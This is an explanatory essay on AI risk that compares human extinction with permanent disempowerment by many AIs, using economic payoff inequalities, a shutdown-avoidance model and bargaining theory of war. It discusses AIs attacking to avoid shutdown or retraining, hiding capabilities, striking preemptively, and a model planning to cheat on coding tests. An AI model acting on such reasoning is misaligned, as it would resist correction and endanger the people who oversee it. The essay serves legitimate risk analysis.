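# Human extinction and loss of control to many AIs: two routes to catastrophe compared

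## What extinction and loss of control mean

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry about two outcomes in particular. The first is human extinction, in which everyone dies. The second is loss of control, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but AI systems run the world and what people want has little effect on it. People often treat the two as one in public debate, although they differ in their causes and in what could prevent them.

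One line of argument holds that loss of control to many AIs is more likely than human extinction. On this view, an AI would gain little by killing everyone, whereas AIs that vastly outnumber people and work together well would gradually come to run things, much as subject populations have often overthrown the small ruling classes that lived off their labour. Judging this argument requires fixed definitions, because writers on the subject use several of the key words in more than one sense.

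### The outcomes and their names

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out a strict biological sense of extinction, in which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors would not meet this definition, even if the survivors could not have children, as long as any of them lived. However, the species would count as extinct if people gradually altered their descendants until no *Homo sapiens* remained, even if nobody was killed and perhaps nobody regretted the change. A better definition for comparing catastrophes is the death of every human being, with no descendants that those people would have accepted as their continuation.

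The clause about acceptance matters because some people would welcome AIs as humanity's heirs. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that such "successionist" ideas have gained momentum in recent years. If AIs replaced people who would have refused them as heirs, that would count as extinction, no matter how impressive the AIs were. If half of humanity accepted the heirs and half did not, it is unclear whether that would be extinction, and probably no definition could settle it.

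Disempowerment is a state in which humans are alive but can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence what happens. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they lose so much that they struggle to meet basic needs. Human income equals total income, *Y*, multiplied by the share that goes to humans, *s*, so it falls only if *s* shrinks by a larger factor than *Y* grows. Suppose *Y* grows a hundredfold. If *s* falls from 1 to 0.05, people are five times as rich as before but receive only a twentieth of all income. If *s* falls to 0.001 instead, human income drops to a tenth of its old level, and many people can no longer feed themselves.

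Income is only one side of it. The philosopher Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three conditions:

- domination, where AIs hold illegitimate power over people;
- incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to get food and shelter and to build a good life;
- disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Having power over someone doesn't always mean dominating them. A good basketball coach, for example, gives players orders with their consent and for their benefit. Relative disempowerment is roughly disenfranchisement without incapacitation, while absolute disempowerment involves both.

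An AI takeover is narrower than disempowerment. It occurs when misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from what their developers or users intended, seize effectively all power by means other than payment or trade that they honour. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025, pointed out that a takeover could come through a peaceful settlement, in which an outmatched humanity accepts meagre concessions rather than fight. He compared it to the terms that Britain and the Qing dynasty reached in the Opium Wars, which were perhaps better for China than fighting on but still worse than never having dealt with the British. Concessions that AIs extract by threat therefore count as takeover. It is not takeover if AI-run companies buy one factory after another at prices the owners are glad to accept, even if AIs end up with all the factories.

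Existential catastrophe is the broadest term. It means an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, whether or not anyone dies. Sienicki and Sienicki, who draw on the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, include extinction, permanent disempowerment, and a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never recover. A century of AI rule that people then ended would be a disaster but not an existential catastrophe. Permanence is the hard part to show, because a failure to recover by a given date would not prove that people never could.

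Two questions sort most of these outcomes: whether humans are alive, and whether they are in charge.

| | Humans in charge | Humans not in charge |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans alive** | The present world; also a disaster, or even a permanent collapse, after which the survivors still govern themselves | Disempowerment, whether AIs seized power or acquired it by degrees |
| **Humans dead** | Almost empty: AIs carry out a plan that humans left behind | Extinction, whether or not AIs hold power afterwards |

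Almost no scenarios involve extinction without loss of control, but Bales describes one. If people made a plan and AIs carried it out after everyone had died, humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation.

AI takeover has no cell of its own because it is one way to reach the right-hand column. AIs might seize power and keep people alive, or they might seize it by killing everyone. Everyone might also die without a takeover, for example if terrorists used an obedient AI to design a pathogen. Disempowerment can also happen with or without a takeover. Bales mentions a world where no AI ever tried to seize power, but AI has made the world so complex that people struggle to understand it or shape what happens. When AIs replace people in many small steps, with no coordinated seizure of power, the resulting disempowerment is called gradual disempowerment.

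Bales notes that disenfranchisement could also raise the risk of extinction. Many decisions now lie with people who care whether humanity continues to exist, and humanity would lose that safeguard if AIs without this concern replaced them.

### Four test cases

Suppose that an AI releases a plague. If everyone dies, the plague is an extinction. If a few million people survive in remote places and rebuild, it is neither an extinction nor an existential catastrophe, though it may be the worst event in history. Whether an extinction is also a takeover depends on the AI's goals and on what it controls afterwards. An AI that kills people to clear its own path to power has carried out a takeover. An AI that follows a murderous user's instructions is carrying out the user's goal, and it may control nothing afterwards because it shuts down when the power stations fail a few weeks later.

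Suppose AIs do all the work and everyone lives like a rich pensioner, on dividends and state payments. Wealth without work does not establish relative disempowerment, since today's pensioners also live partly on what others produce and they still vote. A usable criterion, from Sienicki and Sienicki, is whether people keep a practical ability to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI activity. People who keep that ability have delegated the work, but they are permanently disempowered if they lose it and have no realistic way to regain it, which could happen without any takeover.

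The term "extinction" may not cover all of the worst outcomes. A few thousand people could survive in a reserve, cared for by AIs that control the rest of the planet. Humanity would not be extinct, but these people would be disempowered, because even with good food and medicine they would have no say in anything. If the AIs had seized the planet, there would also have been a takeover. Almost everyone else would presumably have died or left no descendants, and humanity's potential would be lost. The definitions put this case in the same cell as the rich pensioners, so the table can't be used to rank outcomes by how bad they are.

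In the last case, humans still vote, parliaments sit and ministers sign papers, but none of this changes what the AIs that manage the economy and the police do. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as formal authority that persists while effective influence disappears. It is disempowerment, and it would be difficult to notice, because elections with and without influence look the same from outside until voters want something other than what the AIs are already doing. Bales adds that votes might still decide matters while AIs in effect determine how people vote, by shaping what they believe and prefer. He does not count this as disenfranchisement, strictly speaking, but he thinks it raises similar issues.

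### What control means for a whole species

The word "control" is harder to apply to eight billion people than to a driver. Even authors who discuss loss of control at length rarely define control, Chin and colleagues complain. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does. Someone who hopes to win an honest lottery is not in control, because they could win only by luck.

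Control in this sense requires four things. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and later reset them. A loop of sensing, deciding and intervening must be working. The system must have enough capacity to cope with the obstacles it meets, which Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must fit those of the whole well enough.

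A company can check itself against these conditions, but humanity has no central authority, stated objectives or designed steering mechanism. Its goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade and imitate one another, and its resilience has come from having many institutions that fail for unrelated reasons. Chin and colleagues therefore understand control at this scale as humanity's collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. They illustrate the loop with the ozone layer, which began to recover without anyone being in charge of humanity. Scientists found that emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were thinning the layer, governments agreed to ban the chemicals, the bans took effect, and the layer has been slowly recovering.

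Some theorists deny that there was ever any control to lose. Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec, who regard control over politics or public debate as a fantasy because they think an outsider can perturb such a system but never command it. Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues answer that anyone who can do this and reliably get the results they want already has imperfect but meaningful control. That seems right, and the ozone case fits it well.

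Erdil, in his conversation with Patel, doubted the phrase for a different reason. If "losing control of the future" means that biological humans will not make all the important decisions for ever, he expects that to happen with or without AI. He would be surprised if recognisable humans with a recognisable culture were still deciding everything a million years from now. This is a fair objection to any definition of control that requires people to stay as they are. It has less force against a definition based on resetting goals, because people who chose to change, and could have chosen otherwise, were exercising control.

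On this account, control comes in degrees and is always relative to someone and to some level of goal. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, courts that receive too much AI-generated fake evidence become worse at judging cases, even though no AI rules them. Control over AI systems also differs from control over the future. A company might lose control of one rogue system while humanity as a whole can still direct its future. It is also possible that thousands of sensible decisions to delegate could together produce a world that nobody can redirect, even if every company keeps control of its own AIs.

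Chin and colleagues use "loss of control" so broadly that it covers everyday events, such as people missing trains or governments losing elections. The argument concerns a much narrower catastrophe, permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but can never again reset its goals.

### The argument in numbered premises

1. *Killing everyone would gain an AI little.* Erdil told Patel that AIs which already received almost all of the income in the economy would benefit only slightly from taking the rest, while breaking the rules they had grown up under would cost them something. A power imbalance alone, he said, does not tell anyone what will happen. The United States could easily invade Guatemala, and does not.

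2. *AIs will vastly outnumber humans.* Bales thinks that AI systems might eventually do so if phones, computers, televisions and cars all contain them. He adds that it is unclear how to count them. One possible unit is the instance, a single running copy of a model, of which there may be millions at once.

3. *AIs will coordinate better than humans do.* Patel's grounds are that AIs are copies of one another and have lower transaction costs when they deal with each other, so that they should find it easier to work together than to work with people.

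4. *Humans will live off what AIs produce.* People would own the capital and contribute little or no work, and their income would come out of the surplus, which is what workers produce beyond the cost of keeping them working. The blog post *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) has a name for people in this position: a rentier class.

5. *Minorities in that position tend to lose it.* The AI researcher David Duvenaud, in an interview by Robert Wilbin, recalled the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections and yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He also asked how kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. Other versions of the premise rest on violent cases, in which the people who did the work overthrew those who lived from it.

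*Conclusion.* Loss of control is a likelier catastrophe than extinction.

The conclusion only compares the two outcomes, so it could be true whether both are improbable or both are likely. The premise that AIs would gain little from killing people is meant to lower the estimate for extinction. The other four premises are meant to raise the estimate for loss of control. Numbers and coordination would give AIs the means to displace people, dependence would leave people vulnerable, and history is supposed to show what usually happens to people in that position. The people who supplied these premises don't all reach the same conclusion. Erdil cited the small gain from dispossessing humans as a reason to doubt that AIs would take over at all, and Patel disagreed with him, citing coordination among copies.

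## What an AI would gain by attacking humanity

An AI strong enough to defeat humanity might also be able to get rich peacefully. Matthew Barnett made this argument in comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a 2024 essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. An AI that cares only about paperclips could try to seize the world and make paperclips out of what it took, or it could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services, and buy a huge number of paperclips with the money. Being able to seize the world doesn't settle which plan is better for the AI, because both have drawbacks.

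Barnett thinks an AI would have a lot to lose by trying to seize power. War is wasteful, and everyone whose plans the takeover would spoil, including other AIs, would have a reason to fight back. Someone might discover the plot early, perhaps while the AI was recruiting allies, and if the AI lost, people would probably shut it down. Even an easy takeover might leave the AI slightly worse off than trade would have.

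He adds that as seizure gets easier, its benefit over compromise can shrink. AIs that could quickly overrun humanity would probably also produce far more than people do, so people would hold little worth taking and could do little to threaten the rest of the wealth. But strength and wealth need not rise together, since an AI that works for its owner without pay could become very strong and still own nothing.

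Barnett also argues that if powerful agents with different values always tried to seize power from one another, as the usual case for expecting takeover implies, history would contain far more attempts than it does. His own values differ at least somewhat from those of almost everyone else on Earth, yet other people have not violently disempowered him. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most people live among rough equals and under police forces, so an attempt to take over the world would almost certainly fail. We can infer little from their restraint about an agent that would almost certainly succeed.

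Erdil's version, from the interview with Patel, concerns AIs that begin as a small part of the human workforce and end up doing nearly all the work. He granted that if these AIs somehow coordinated on a takeover, they could probably succeed. But he noted that the United States doesn't invade Guatemala or take Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants refuse contact with outsiders, though it could do either. When Patel suggested that there was too little to gain, Erdil agreed but said the deeper reason was that robbing humans would also damage the rules that help everyone coordinate.

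Guatemala is a less comforting example than it sounds, because in 1954 the CIA organised a coup that removed its elected president. The United States had no interest in conquering the country, but it wanted to influence who governed it.

Patel replied that history has many counterexamples. The East India Company could have kept trading with the Mughals and the many states of India, but it took over instead, even though it depended on Indian labour throughout. Erdil answered that the Company had started out by trading, and did not pursue the subject further. Patel also noted that the Native Americans lost even though their conquerors were fighting each other. Hernán Cortés had to interrupt his conquest of Mexico to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him.

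A strong party has more reason to attack a weak one that still owns a lot, so the two sets of examples conflict less than the exchange suggests. Sentinel Island has almost nothing that the United States lacks, whereas India had far more wealth than the East India Company when the conquest began.

### The choice as an inequality

The same point can be put in numbers. Treat all AIs as one group making a single decision, which is a large simplification, and count everything of value in the economy as 1. Humans hold a share *s*, so the AIs have 1 − *s* if they keep the peace. If they attack, they win with probability *p*. Winning gives them everything except the fraction *d* that the war destroys. Losing leaves them with *f*, which is zero if people delete them all. The attack pays only if

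*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f* > 1 − *s*

Suppose that victory is certain (*p* = 1) and that the war destroys 2% of everything (*d* = 0.02). If the human share *s* is 1%, the AIs end up with 98% of the original total by attacking and 99% by keeping the peace, so they are better off not attacking. If the human share is 30%, they end up with 98% by attacking and 70% by keeping the peace, so an attack makes them 40% richer. When victory is certain, the AIs gain by attacking only if *s* is larger than *d*.

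Victory may not be certain. The table shows what the AIs gain or lose by attacking, compared with peace, assuming the war destroys 2% and a failed attack leaves them with nothing.

| Chance of success | Gain if humans hold 1% | Gain if humans hold 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.01 | +0.28 |
| 90% | −0.11 | +0.18 |
| 80% | −0.21 | +0.08 |
| 70% | −0.30 | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.21 |

With a human share of 30%, the AIs break even if an attack has about a 71% chance of success. With a share of 1%, no chance of success is high enough for them to break even. Between these shares, the penalty for failure matters a good deal. If defeated AIs could expect to keep half of everything, the break-even point for the 30% case would fall to about 42%.

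The inequality also treats every extra unit of resources as equally valuable to an AI. An AI with diminishing returns would be more cautious. If its satisfaction rose with the square root of what it owned, it would need a success rate of about 85% in the 30% case. An AI whose wants were easily satisfied would have no material reason to attack. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, compared what an AI could expect from cooperation with what it could expect from successful and failed aggression. He suggested building easily satisfied systems if robustly safe ones proved infeasible. But many goals have no natural limit. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) accepts that an AI could expect losses as well as gains from disempowering humanity, but argues that massive power would still serve many open-ended goals better than moderate power.

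The attack in this inequality would benefit AIs by giving them the human share, which they could take without killing anyone. They would need a further reason to kill everyone, such as making victory easier or removing a later danger. Whether people would survive once AIs held all power is a separate question.

### What the human share measures

Erdil considers AIs that already receive almost all of the income in the economy. But AIs generally can't own property today. If that were still true when they did all the work, their owners would receive the income, and *s* would be close to 100%. In purely material terms, the AIs would then have nothing to lose, and any chance of success would justify an attack. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under today's law, humans and AIs will probably each do best by disempowering or destroying the other. They propose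 rights that would let AIs trade with people in many small, mutually beneficial transactions, so that both sides would benefit from peace.

This is in tension with another premise of the larger argument, that humans will live off what AIs produce. The more people collect, the more AIs would gain by taking it from them. The two premises are compatible if the economy grows enormously, since people could then live well on a 1% share, but they are harder to reconcile if humans keep a third of everything.

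The human share of the economy would change over time, and early on it would be large. Suppose again that the war destroys 2% of the economy and that failure leaves the AIs with nothing. If the AIs hold a tenth of the economy, they gain on average from attacking once their chance of success exceeds about 10%. That threshold rises to about 51% if they hold half, and 92% if they hold nine-tenths. The low-payoff argument therefore applies mainly to the end of the transition, and offers little reassurance about a period when AIs are already powerful but still hold a small share of the economy.

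An AI that cares about the distant future would give less weight to this year's income than to who will own everything that is ever built. Patel suggested that this might favour people, because most resources are in space and AIs would rather build on Mars than in New York. That argument works if people leave space to the AIs. But if people earn 1% of income and hold legal title, through governments or shares, to 30% of whatever anyone eventually settles, a patient AI deciding whether to attack would count their share as 30%, not 1%.

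A war might destroy things only once, while humans receive their share of output every year. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a permanent claim to 1% of annual output is worth about a third of one year's output, even without growth. AIs that were certain to win would therefore gain from a war that cost them a tenth of a year's output, if the economy then recovered. When the human share is 1%, the prospect of war deters an attack only if the war would do lasting harm.

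The most plausible lasting harm to the AIs is the damage to shared rules that Erdil describes. AIs that watched other AIs confiscate human property might trust one another less afterwards, which would make every later contract between them more expensive. Or they might treat humans as a special case and go on trusting one another. Nobody has a good estimate of this loss. If humans hold 1% of everything, the AIs would gain from taking it only if the loss were less than 1% of everything.

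### Safety as the prize

An AI might attack to stop people from shutting it down or retraining it, even if they owned nothing it wanted. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI with this motive. The AI earns a reward of 1 at each time step until people shut it down, which happens with probability *q* per step. It discounts the future by a factor *γ*, so with *γ* = 0.99 a reward one step away is worth 99% of a reward now. If it never attacks, its expected total is 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *q*)). If it attacks at once, it loses *C* and that step's reward, then earns 1 at every later step with no risk of shutdown, for a total of *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*.

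With *γ* = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, peace is worth 50.25 steps of reward and an attack is worth 99 − *C*, so the AI does better to attack if *C* is below 48.75. With *γ* = 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it does better to attack only if *C* is below about 3.74. With *γ* = 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown, the AI would not attack even if *C* were zero, because it cares too little about the future rewards that an attack would protect.

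Saklakov assumes that the attack always succeeds. If it could fail, and failure meant shutdown, then even an attack that destroyed nothing would need a success rate of at least 51% in the main example. The material argument requires a far higher rate. An AI that was perfectly safe from the start could expect 100, so the threat of shutdown cuts the value of peace roughly in half. If the human share is 1%, peace is then worth about 0.50 to the AIs, rather than the 0.99 calculated earlier. They would lose far less from a war that destroyed 2% of everything.

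The result depends on how serious the threat is. With *γ* still at 0.99, an attack no longer benefits the AI, even at no cost, once the chance of shutdown falls below about one in ten thousand per step. People in Erdil's late economy might be that harmless, since they would own very little and AIs would run the power stations. They could still be dangerous if they were able to train new AIs with different goals. Retraining poses a similar threat. For an AI that cares about its present goal, having that goal replaced is almost as bad as being switched off, because either way it stops working towards that goal.

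Saklakov also claims that almost any misaligned AI would have an incentive to avoid shutdown, citing a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about randomly chosen reward functions. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges several theorems of this type, including Turner's. Carlsmith reports a related objection from Ben Garfinkel that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to expect cars not to work. Engineers choose the arrangement, and developers likewise choose how they train an AI, so what holds for most possible goals may not hold for the goals that training produces. Carlsmith notes that how precisely developers can control the result is an open empirical question.

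Patience makes an AI more dangerous in Saklakov's model, but less dangerous in the one economist Henry Thompson presents in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). Thompson imagines an all-powerful AI that wants zinc, which people produce, and that gives no weight to human welfare. If it steals all the zinc at once, people have little reason to produce more. It can instead tax them, taking a moderate amount each period and leaving them enough to make production worthwhile. Suppose stealing yields 10 now and 2 in every later period, while taxing yields 6 every period. Taxing is then the better plan for any AI with a discount factor above 0.5. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be more patient than that, and warns that training AIs to care only about the short term could make powerful ones more predatory.

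The models differ on patience because people have such different roles in them. In Saklakov's, people are only a danger, so a patient AI has reason to get rid of them. In Thompson's, they supply zinc and can't fight back, so a patient AI has reason to keep them working. Thompson argues that people could remain useful even if the AI were better than them at producing zinc, because it would have more valuable uses for its computing power. But this protects people only while their work is worth more than what the land and energy they use could otherwise produce. If a machine can mine zinc for less than it costs to feed a miner, the AI has no reason to keep the miner. Even where Thompson's argument holds, people avoid extinction but lose control, because they live as subjects of what he calls a "rational autocrat".

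### Whether an AI would weigh the costs

All these calculations assume an AI that compares its options and picks the best one. Carlsmith lists what must be true of an AI for this assumption to make sense. It must be able to make plans, its behaviour must follow from them, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. Takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about results in the world, over a period long enough both to win power and to use it. For example, an assistant with five minutes to fetch coffee would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

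An AI that meets these conditions still has to find takeover worthwhile. Carlsmith names five factors that affect this, and four correspond roughly to terms in the inequality. Satisfaction is how much the AI values its best option without a takeover (1 − *s*). Ambition is how much it values the world it would control after winning (1 − *d*). The other two are its chance of success (*p*) and its aversion to a failed attempt, which depends on *f*. The inequality has no term for the fifth factor, inhibition, which is how much the AI dislikes what it would have to do to take over, such as lying or killing.

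In a follow-up essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith illustrates this with an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with $10 million. If she succeeds, she will have to leave the country and live under a false name, which makes the money worth less to her. If she fails, she may go to prison. She may also like her job and think that stealing is wrong. The company can protect its money by improving its security, paying her well and hiring honest people. Carlsmith thinks that developers have similar options with AIs, and that few of them require an AI with perfect values.

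An AI's ambition depends on which takeovers are available to it. Carlsmith notes that someone might accept a flourishing kingdom if it were handed to them, but not want it if they had to destroy it with nuclear weapons to get it. An AI could likewise want one kind of takeover and be indifferent to another. If it needed allies with different values, it would also have to share the gains with them.

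Carlsmith's main conclusion is that the classic argument for AI takeover depends heavily on takeover being very easy. He recalls Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This is rational only if takeover has practically no downside. If there is even a 1% chance that the attempt would end with the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed, the plan looks foolish. But if takeover is easy and there are many ways to do it, the AI can ignore the risk of failure, and it can probably find a method that avoids whatever it is reluctant to do. For example, an AI with a firm rule against killing might build another system without the rule.

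Carlsmith thinks it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would be this powerful if progress were very fast. He is not certain, because many slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and some would be working to restrain it. But the same reasoning applies to a group of AIs that could easily take over together, or to many AIs that each stopped obeying at around the same time, and he expects these situations to be harder to avoid.

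An AI that can own things can value a peaceful option even if its values barely overlap with ours. Barnett's paperclip maker, for example, shares none of its customers' values but still values its wages. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's 2024 essay guessed that a misaligned AI would place almost no value on its best peaceful option because there would be so little overlap. This guess is more plausible for an AI that people don't allow to earn anything, or one that expects people to replace it next year.

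Erdil told Patel that the strongest reason to doubt a takeover was AIs' own preferences, more than the small payoff. He asked Patel to try to imagine the AIs of the day attempting one. Patel replied that OpenAI had published examples of a model planning, in its written reasoning, to cheat on coding problems. Erdil compared this to giving students a test with the answers printed on the back. He has a point, since cheating on a test is a long way from conquest. But a student who cheats whenever the answers are within reach has weak inhibitions, and inhibition is the only item on Carlsmith's list that could still stop an AI when all the others favour attack.

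AIs might also get the calculation wrong. In the 30% case, an AI that puts its chance of success at 80% will attack even if the true figure is 20%. One overconfident group could start a war even if most AIs judged correctly, although that group would also be more likely to lose. Mistakes can also prevent attacks, since an AI may never consider a takeover that would have benefited it. Carlsmith compares this to a sociopath who would feel no guilt about robbing an elderly neighbour but never thinks of doing it.

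### Lawful acts that kill

In a reply to Barnett beneath Carlsmith's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that people should fear other outcomes besides violent or unlawful takeovers. He offered two deliberately extreme examples. In one, AIs invent an ideology as infectious as communism and Christianity combined, and people willingly starve so that the robot economy can grow. In the other, AIs bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution and cover the ocean floor with fusion-powered factories that copy themselves. The oceans boil, and everyone dies except the people who took the bribes and received special protection.

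Barnett answered that genuine persuasion is hard to tell from propaganda. He also said he would call boiling the oceans both violent and unlawful, which puts it among the scenarios he had argued against. Kokotajlo then asked him to replace the bribes with legal lobbying, and pointed out that we don't call coal companies violent even though their pollution melts ice caps and causes floods. Barnett had already conceded that his argument does not cover a lawful and peaceful transfer of control.

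Kokotajlo seems right that this is a gap, whatever one thinks of the oceans. In his second example, the AIs need not want anyone dead or want anything that people own. They are only running factories, so they never compare what they would gain from war with what they would gain from peace. They don't take the harm to people into account unless a law makes them, and then they might find it cheap to build somewhere else. Whether such a law exists and is enforced depends on how much influence people still have when the factories go up.

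## Why humans and AIs might fight even when a deal is better for both

The calculation of what AIs would gain by attacking assumed that the human share was fixed, but people facing a stronger opponent could give some of it up. If they gave up enough, AIs would no longer gain by attacking, and people would prefer even a small share to nothing. Both sides would therefore do worse in a war than under such a deal.

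The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated this as the central puzzle about war. He argued that even if each side expected to gain more than it lost, we still have to explain what stopped them from settling on roughly the result they expected and avoiding the losses from fighting. This approach is called the bargaining model of war.

### The range of acceptable deals

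Fearon imagines two people dividing $100. They can keep whatever split they agree on, or they can each pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. On average, fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20). Neither will accept less than $30, but any split that gives each of them more than that leaves both better off than fighting.

The same reasoning works when one side is stronger. Suppose that AIs would win a war with humans 70% of the time, and that the war would do each side damage worth 20 out of a total of 100. AIs can expect 50 from fighting and humans can expect 10, so both prefer any deal that gives AIs between 50 and 90. If AIs now hold only 30, they have a reason to attack, but people can remove it by handing over slightly more than 20. In general, if AIs win with probability *p*, and war does damage *a* to AIs and *h* to humans (as fractions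 of the total), both sides prefer any deal that gives AIs a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *h*. The width of this range is the combined damage, so an acceptable deal always exists if war does any damage.

Fearon measures these costs against what each side would gain by winning, so a side that cares little about the prize has high costs even if it would suffer hardly any damage. He also assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the two sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. Under these fairly weak assumptions, there are three possible reasons they might still fight: private information, indivisible goods, and promises that can't be trusted.

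The philosopher Goldstein applies the model to humans and AIs in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* and argues that several of the usual causes of peace could be missing. He considers AIs with roughly human-level power and counts any large, sustained, violent conflict as a war, including a civil war.

### Misjudging who would win

If both sides expect to win, they may see no acceptable deal. Suppose AIs and people are fighting over something worth 100 to each side, and each would lose 20 by fighting. If AIs put their chance of victory at 70% and people put their own at 80%, AIs expect 50 from fighting and people expect 60, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. With losses of this size, this happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 140%.

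Fearon thought that rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could tell each other what they know, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength, and some advantages disappear once the other side learns of them. Before the war of 1904–05, Japan was stronger than Russia's leaders believed. They had no reason to trust Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's forces, and Japan would have been less likely to win if it had explained its plan.

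An AI could be in Japan's position. If its best weapon were a flaw in the software that runs power stations, it could prove its strength only by revealing the flaw, which engineers would then repair. *Agenda*, a proposal for ways to trade with partly misaligned AIs, adds that people might immediately shut down an AI that admitted its real goals in order to negotiate.

Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds of winning a war between humans and AIs would be hard to judge. Developers test AIs with benchmarks, but nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, into a chance of winning a war. There has never been a war between humans and AIs, and much of the fighting might be digital. Biological weapons might be useless against AIs. Even developers have little insight into how their systems make decisions, and the systems can behave unexpectedly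 in conditions unlike those in training.

Goldstein recognises that all this might leave both sides equally unsure, so they could still agree on the odds. But he expects them to disagree, partly because AIs may analyse evidence differently and partly because many people will assume that AIs can never be more than docile tools. People who assume this would be certain of victory and so see no reason to bargain.

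Human overconfidence seems the greater danger of the two. Fearon points out that rational leaders should lower their estimate of their chances of winning a war when a rival refuses to back down, but he knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so. An AI much more capable than people would probably judge the odds well. To correct people who overestimated their own chances, it would have to demonstrate its power convincingly without starting the war it hoped to avoid.

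### Goods that nobody can divide

Some disputes seem to be over things that can't be divided. Besiroglu gave Patel the example of ground that people consider sacred and won't trade for anything. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and two princes couldn't share it. An AI's off switch looks similar, because people either can shut the AI down or can't.

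Fearon doubted that such goods cause many wars, since the winner can compensate the loser with money or with concessions on something else. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts between families. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a war over a throne is already a kind of lottery. The two sides could instead draw lots, with the same chances that each would have had in a war, and avoid the deaths and expense of fighting. But the loser could reject the result and fight anyway.

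Powell concludes that when two sides want something they can't divide, the obstacle to a deal is that nobody can hold them to it, so indivisible goods are not a separate cause of war. For example, people and an AI could draw lots for control of the AI's off switch. But if the AI lost the draw and still had a 70% chance of winning a fight, it would have a strong reason to fight.

### When power is shifting

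The same difficulty arises when one side is growing stronger, even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. Suppose that humans and AIs have 100 units to divide every year for ten years, or 1,000 in all. In a war, each side loses 20, and the winner takes everything from then on. In the first year, each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect to get 480 from an immediate war. An equal split would give each side 50 a year, or 500 in all, so both would prefer it to war.

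Now suppose that the AIs' chance of winning will jump to 90% in the second year. With 900 left to divide, they could then expect 790 from a war, so they would no longer settle for the 450 the equal split would give them. People would get at most 110 over the last nine years. Even if the AIs gave them the whole of the first year's 100, people would end up with no more than 210, so on these numbers they would do better to strike first, at once, and expect 480.

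AIs would like to promise restraint, because an early war would be bad for them too, but humans would have little reason to trust a promise that AIs could break once they were strong enough. In Fearon's analysis, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, and it may do so even if it never expects to be invaded. He argues that the United States fought the Gulf War of 1991 because it feared the bargaining power Iraq would gain by dominating the oil supply, even though it did not fear an Iraqi invasion. Goldstein adds that the rising side may foresee the attack and strike first.

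The historian A. J. P. Taylor believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon, who quotes him, is more cautious about 1914. Germany's leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and this made them more willing to risk war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. A power shift can therefore make war more likely without being enough to cause it.

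Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down if the amount the rising side could secure by force grows by more than the bargaining surplus from one period to the next. The surplus is everything there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. In the example, the surplus is 40, because a war in the first year would be worth 960 to the two sides together. The amount the rising side could secure by force grows by 310, from 480 to 790. Even a jump from 50% to just over 60% would have been too large.

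The speed of the change matters as well as its size. If the AIs' chance of winning rose from 50% to 90% in equal steps over the ten years, the AIs could offer humans enough each year to prevent an attack. Humans would need about 90 of the first year's 100 to keep the peace, but the share they needed would fall each year until, in the last, they would keep the peace even if they got nothing. Humanity would then have lost everything without a war.

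Goldstein expects the shift to be fast. Developers can make AIs more capable by using more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as systems grow, and AIs can help build better AIs. He suggests capping increases in capability. AIs might have their own reasons to accept a cap because, as Fearon notes, a rising state can avoid an attack by limiting its own strength.

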